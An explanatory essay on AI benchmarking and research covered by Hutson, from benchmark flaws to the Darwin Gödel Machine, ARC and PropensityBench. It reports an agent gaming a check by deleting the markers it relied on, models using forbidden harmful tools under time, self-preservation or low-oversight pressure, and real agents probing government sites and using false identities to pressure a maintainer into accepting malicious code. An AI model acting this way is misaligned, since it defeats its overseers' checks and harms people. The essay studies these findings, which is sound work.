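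Blalock and colleagues found that many pruning methods shrink a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, and that light pruning sometimes improves accuracy. But they could not determine how much the methods had improved over three decades. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a summary of Hutson's article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that pruning techniques "haven't improved in a decade". That may be true, but the study did not establish it. The confusion continued at least until 2023, when *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* reported that badly chosen hyperparameters in several papers had further distorted the comparisons.

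Hutson's article also describes *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), in which Kevin Musgrave and colleagues tested loss functions used to train networks to judge which images are alike. A loss function is a formula that measures how wrong a network is during training. After equally careful tuning, most of the loss functions, including old ones, performed about the same.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found a similar result for methods that protect image classifiers from attack. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Projected gradient descent finds such a change by repeatedly nudging every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error and pulling the image back if it gets too far from the original. Developers can then train the classifier on the altered images. Kolter found that this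 older defense could match newer ones if researchers stopped the training earlier.

Kolter thought incentives were partly the cause. TechSpot reported his view that researchers would rather invent an algorithm and tweak it than tune an old one, because it is harder to get a paper out of tuning. The philosophers' paper *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a rule that makes this worse, by which a new algorithm is accepted largely for beating the best previous score on a benchmark. A researcher who finds that the old method was already good enough therefore has little to publish.

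### Why AI advanced anyway

Hutson's evidence in his third article was about small changes within particular subfields, where tuning can easily create or erase a gain of a point or two. In the same month, OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which nobody could have produced by tuning a language model from 2015. Someone who read the article as a report that AI had stalled would have been badly wrong about the following years.

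Blalock and colleagues found that pruning a network generally helped less than switching to a better design. The largest gains since then have come from switching to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and from making those models much larger. A subfield can therefore spend years on doubtful refinements while AI as a whole advances quickly. Blalock told Hutson that research was like a venture capitalist's portfolio, in which some businesses fail and others are "working spectacularly well". Hutson's article gave good reason to doubt a claim of a 1 percent improvement, but little basis for predicting how capable AI would become.

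In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but still thinks they drove progress. The models that did best on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, also tended to do best on other datasets. This was surprising because researchers had put the test data on the internet, where statisticians would have kept it secret, and competed over it for years, which should have produced models that were good at one test and nothing else. When researchers trained the main models from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, the accuracy scores changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

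Hardt concludes that we can trust the rankings but not the scores. This is compatible with Hutson's third article because Hardt is discussing well-known models that many people had worked hard to improve. A ranking is much less informative when one model has been tuned for weeks and the other not at all.

### Benchmarks in the age of language models

Hardt thinks language models have broken the arrangement that worked for ImageNet. Developers train them on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know how much of a test, or of similar questions, was in a model's training data. A weaker model may score higher because it had more training relevant to the test. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. This is a good idea, but outsiders can apply it only to models whose owners allow them to do the training.

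Developers now test a model on many tasks and combine the results into one ranking, which creates another difficulty. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and comes second to it on the third, so A averages 1.33 and B averages 1.67. Then someone adds two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A now averages 2, and B, still at 1.67, takes the lead, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders of popular benchmarks in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied.

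By October 2026, Hardt regarded benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) include defining what a benchmark is supposed to measure, preparing for the possibility that models have seen the questions, and using statistics to compare models. Statistical comparisons would have caught the lucky runs that the Montreal student described in 2018, so the field has been slow to learn this lesson.

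How much this matters depends on how people use a score. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide research without proving that a system is ready for use. Hardt's evidence from ImageNet supports using benchmarks to guide research, since a researcher can rely on a ranking to tell which of two designs is more promising. But a hospital needs to know how often a system will be wrong about its own patients, and Hardt found that such error rates do not carry over from one dataset to another.

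Good tests are also becoming harder to write. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models. Researchers also disagree about what tests for AGI, such as ARC, should measure. Hardt expects the most serious difficulty to be a shortage of capable human examiners. Developers can ask one model to grade another, but such judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for some of this bias with a small set of human grades, but when the new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

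## What has Hutson reported about self-improving AI, rule-breaking agents and tests for AGI?

Hutson wrote three articles for IEEE Spectrum in 2025 about research that uses benchmarks for more than ranking AI systems. The June article was about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses its benchmark scores to choose which versions of itself to develop further. In September he asked whether any test could show that a machine had reached AGI. The November article was about PropensityBench, which measures how often agents use a forbidden tool under pressure.

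### A program that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. In practice such proofs are almost never possible. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the language model that runs the agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment, changing the code and then testing whether the agent does better.

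Their program starts with one simple agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have a better chance, and agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one, but no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark tests and proposes one new feature.
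3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get 200 in all.

Hutson wrote that the program keeps every agent. The paper's introduction gives the same impression, but according to its description of the method, the program discards any child that does not run or can no longer edit code. It does keep mediocre agents, which mattered because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent.

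After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is more trustworthy, because a search that keeps the highest of many scores will also keep some lucky ones.

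The improvements were fairly ordinary. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the changes also helped when they switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent scored 19 percent and the best agent scored 59.5 percent.

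Two comparisons suggest that both ideas in the program's name contributed to its progress. When the original agent made all the changes, rather than the improved versions, progress soon tapered off. When the program had no archive and always built on its latest version, a bad change made later improvements harder to achieve.

But the program only learned to make better use of Claude, and the language model itself never changed. The program also could not change its rules for choosing parents, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Hutson's takeoff argument requires a system that can improve the model as well. Zhang and colleagues say the program could in principle rewrite a model's training code, but they left that for later because training is so expensive.

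The researchers ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, recorded every change, and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But they warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify bad behaviour over many generations. They saw a small example of bad behaviour in a side experiment, where they asked the program to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on, which is another case of the dog treat problem.

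### Whether a good coder is a good improver

The method assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). They took the family tree from a finished search and compared each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. If the assumption held, the two should have been strongly correlated. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Squaring these figures shows that an agent's own score accounted for about 8 and 15 percent of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

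Wang and colleagues instead judge an agent by its family's pass rate, which is the number of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants divided by the number they took. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its children pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 24 of 40. A scores higher on its own, but its family's pass rate is 20/60, or 33 percent, while B's is 32/60, or 53 percent, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. This measure correlated with the descendants' best scores at 0.778 and 0.626, even after the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant.

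The low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. The earliest agents tend to have the lowest scores and the most descendants, so at least one of their descendants is likely to do well. That would weaken the correlation even if good coders were good improvers. Still, a program choosing which agent to build on has the same difficulty, and the family measure does seem to help.

The new program improved more on speed than on the final score. With the same number of tests, its best agent solved 34 tasks in a 60-task set (56.7 percent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3 percent), a difference that could easily be luck. But the new program used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it used 347 hours, compared with 2,385. Part of the saving came from running tests and changes in parallel.

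The paper's claim of "human-level" agent design also rests on close results. On tasks the search had never used, its best agent solved 40.1 percent, while a leading human-designed agent using the same language model solved 39.6 percent. Matching the work of skilled engineers is still impressive for an automated search, especially since the agent it started from solved 34.8 percent.

Later work has raised the scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a successor that reached 78.3 percent on the 60-task set, but it used a different language model, so the search method may not account for the whole gain. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compared two language models and found that the larger one, built specifically for coding, produced weaker self-improvement. The proposed explanation is that an agent has to work out why it failed before it can write a useful fix, and the coding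 model was worse at reasoning.

A fixed test also limits how far such a program can go, because once an agent passes every task, its score cannot be used to work out what to improve next. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes a version in which the test gets harder as the agent gets better. This removes the limit but makes progress harder for people to measure, because a score of 60 percent represents a different level of ability from one month to the next.

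### How much AI research AI now does

These programs are small experiments compared with what the leading companies now do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Some caution is reasonable, because the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

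Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much faster the company works. If people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, the company would complete about 1.35 times as much work as before (1/0.74). The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads the less important projects.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better guide, since METR is an outside evaluator and had a high level of access. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence was open to more than one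 interpretation.

Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without needing people, had not arrived when Anthropic set out its scenarios earlier in 2026. In the most extreme scenario, only computing power would limit progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that whether alignment could be solved in that scenario is "something we are least certain about". Kaplan has since written that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. When Hutson described the feedback loop in 2023, his examples were narrow tools that searched for better network designs. The loop is now much closer to closing, though a doubling in a year is still much slower than "foom".

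### How to recognise general intelligence

An IQ test may mislead when it is used to compare a machine with a person. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so an hour of puzzles can predict a good deal about how someone will cope with unfamiliar work. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for machines. A language model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training. It can also do very well on a vocabulary test and still fail at something a child finds easy.

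The computer scientist François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to make memorised answers less useful. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to find the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. For example, red squares might float above a grey line in every "before" grid and rest on it in every "after" grid. The rule is that red squares fall until they hit something. Most people see this at once, even if they have never seen the puzzle before, because they know how objects fall.

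Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If one program masters a game after ten rounds and another reaches the same level after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, since a developer can increase it with more training data.

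ARC scores from the time of Hutson's article are badly out of date. OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5 percent on the original version in December 2024, using a huge amount of computing power. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version in March 2025, and leading models at first solved only a few percent of it. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 percent on that second version. A third version replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover.

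Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that a right answer does not show that a machine has understood the idea behind a puzzle. For instance, a program might find a rule about the numbers that encode the colours, which happens to give the right grid but has nothing to do with falling. It would fail when the same idea appeared in another form. This is a good reason to vary the puzzles and ask solvers to explain their rules, as well as counting correct answers.

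Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on the Darwin Gödel Machine, prefers to judge AI by its real-world results. A company that wants a new drug does not care whether the AI that found it learned efficiently. His standard seems better for judging AI's effects on the world, while Chollet's seems better for predicting how a system will handle something new. Real-world results also come late, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a warning before AGI arrives.

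Experts looking at the same systems still reach opposite conclusions about AGI. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told Hutson about a panel on when AGI would arrive, where one speaker thought it might never happen and another thought it already had. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a later commentary in Nature in which four researchers, two of them philosophers, argue that existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

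Hutson concludes in IEEE Spectrum's *Will we know artificial general intelligence when we see it?* that "AGI" is convenient shorthand for an aim or a fear, but that it should usually come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark". This is sensible advice, because others can check the claim that a model "solves 85 percent of ARC's second version", but they learn little from the claim that it "is AGI" beyond which definition the speaker prefers. The caveat matters as much as the benchmark, since ARC's designers have had to replace their test twice.

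### Breaking rules under pressure

We can't tell from an agent's abilities how it will use them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a job and two tools that could do it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions prohibited the harmful tool by name and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool then failed every time, with a message saying that the fault lay elsewhere in the system. A model could keep trying, give up, or break the rule by using the harmful tool.

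The scenarios covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. All the tools were simulated, so no model could do real harm. Whenever a model gave up or used its twelve turns, it received a more insistent message, up to twelve in all, from increasingly senior people. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure:

- **Time:** the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.
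- **Money:** the organisation's losses grow until it is close to bankruptcy.
- **Resources:** the agent runs short of computing power, memory or reliable data.
- **Self-preservation:** managers talk about restricting or replacing the agent.
- **Power:** the agent stands to gain authority and access to restricted information.
- **Oversight:** the messages suggest that nobody will notice or punish a violation.

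The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which a model used the harmful tool at least once. For the last column, the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warning in place.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
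| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Some of the rise in the average from 18.6 to 46.9 percent may come from giving the models more chances to break the rule, rather than from pressure. A run without pressure has one stage and a full run has thirteen, and a violation at any stage counts. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7 percent chance of breaking the rule at each stage, it would do so at least once in 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 46 percent, of full runs, which is almost exactly what happened. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39 percent, but its actual figure was 78 percent, so pressure or frustration clearly mattered for some models. A run with twelve neutral reminders would help to separate the two effects.

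The effect of the tool's name is harder to explain away. In one scenario, Sehwag and colleagues changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". Changes like this raised o4-mini's rate of harmful tool use almost fourfold, even though the model was still explicitly warned what the tool did. It had apparently learned to avoid dangerous-sounding words more than dangerous actions. The models also knew the rules, answering "no" over 99 percent of the time when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool. A model's answers about the rules therefore don't reliably show whether it will follow them.

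More capable models were not reliably safer, and later research suggests the same. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants that had to follow environmental regulations, and found that benchmark scores poorly predicted which would comply. Stating the penalty for a violation could even reduce compliance, because a model might treat the fine as worth paying. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) explored a possible remedy, keeping the pressure away from the part of the system that makes the decision.

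These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to misbehave at work. Real tools seldom fail every time while a forbidden one is available, and a model may suspect that such a neat dilemma is a test. But agents have also broken rules outside simulations. OpenAI's agents probed government sites in September 2026, as its second pause showed. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Scientific American reports that it created false identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, and that an agent running on an OpenAI model took a couple of similar actions. These incidents show that agents can seriously misbehave outside invented scenarios, but not how often they do or whether pressure causes it.
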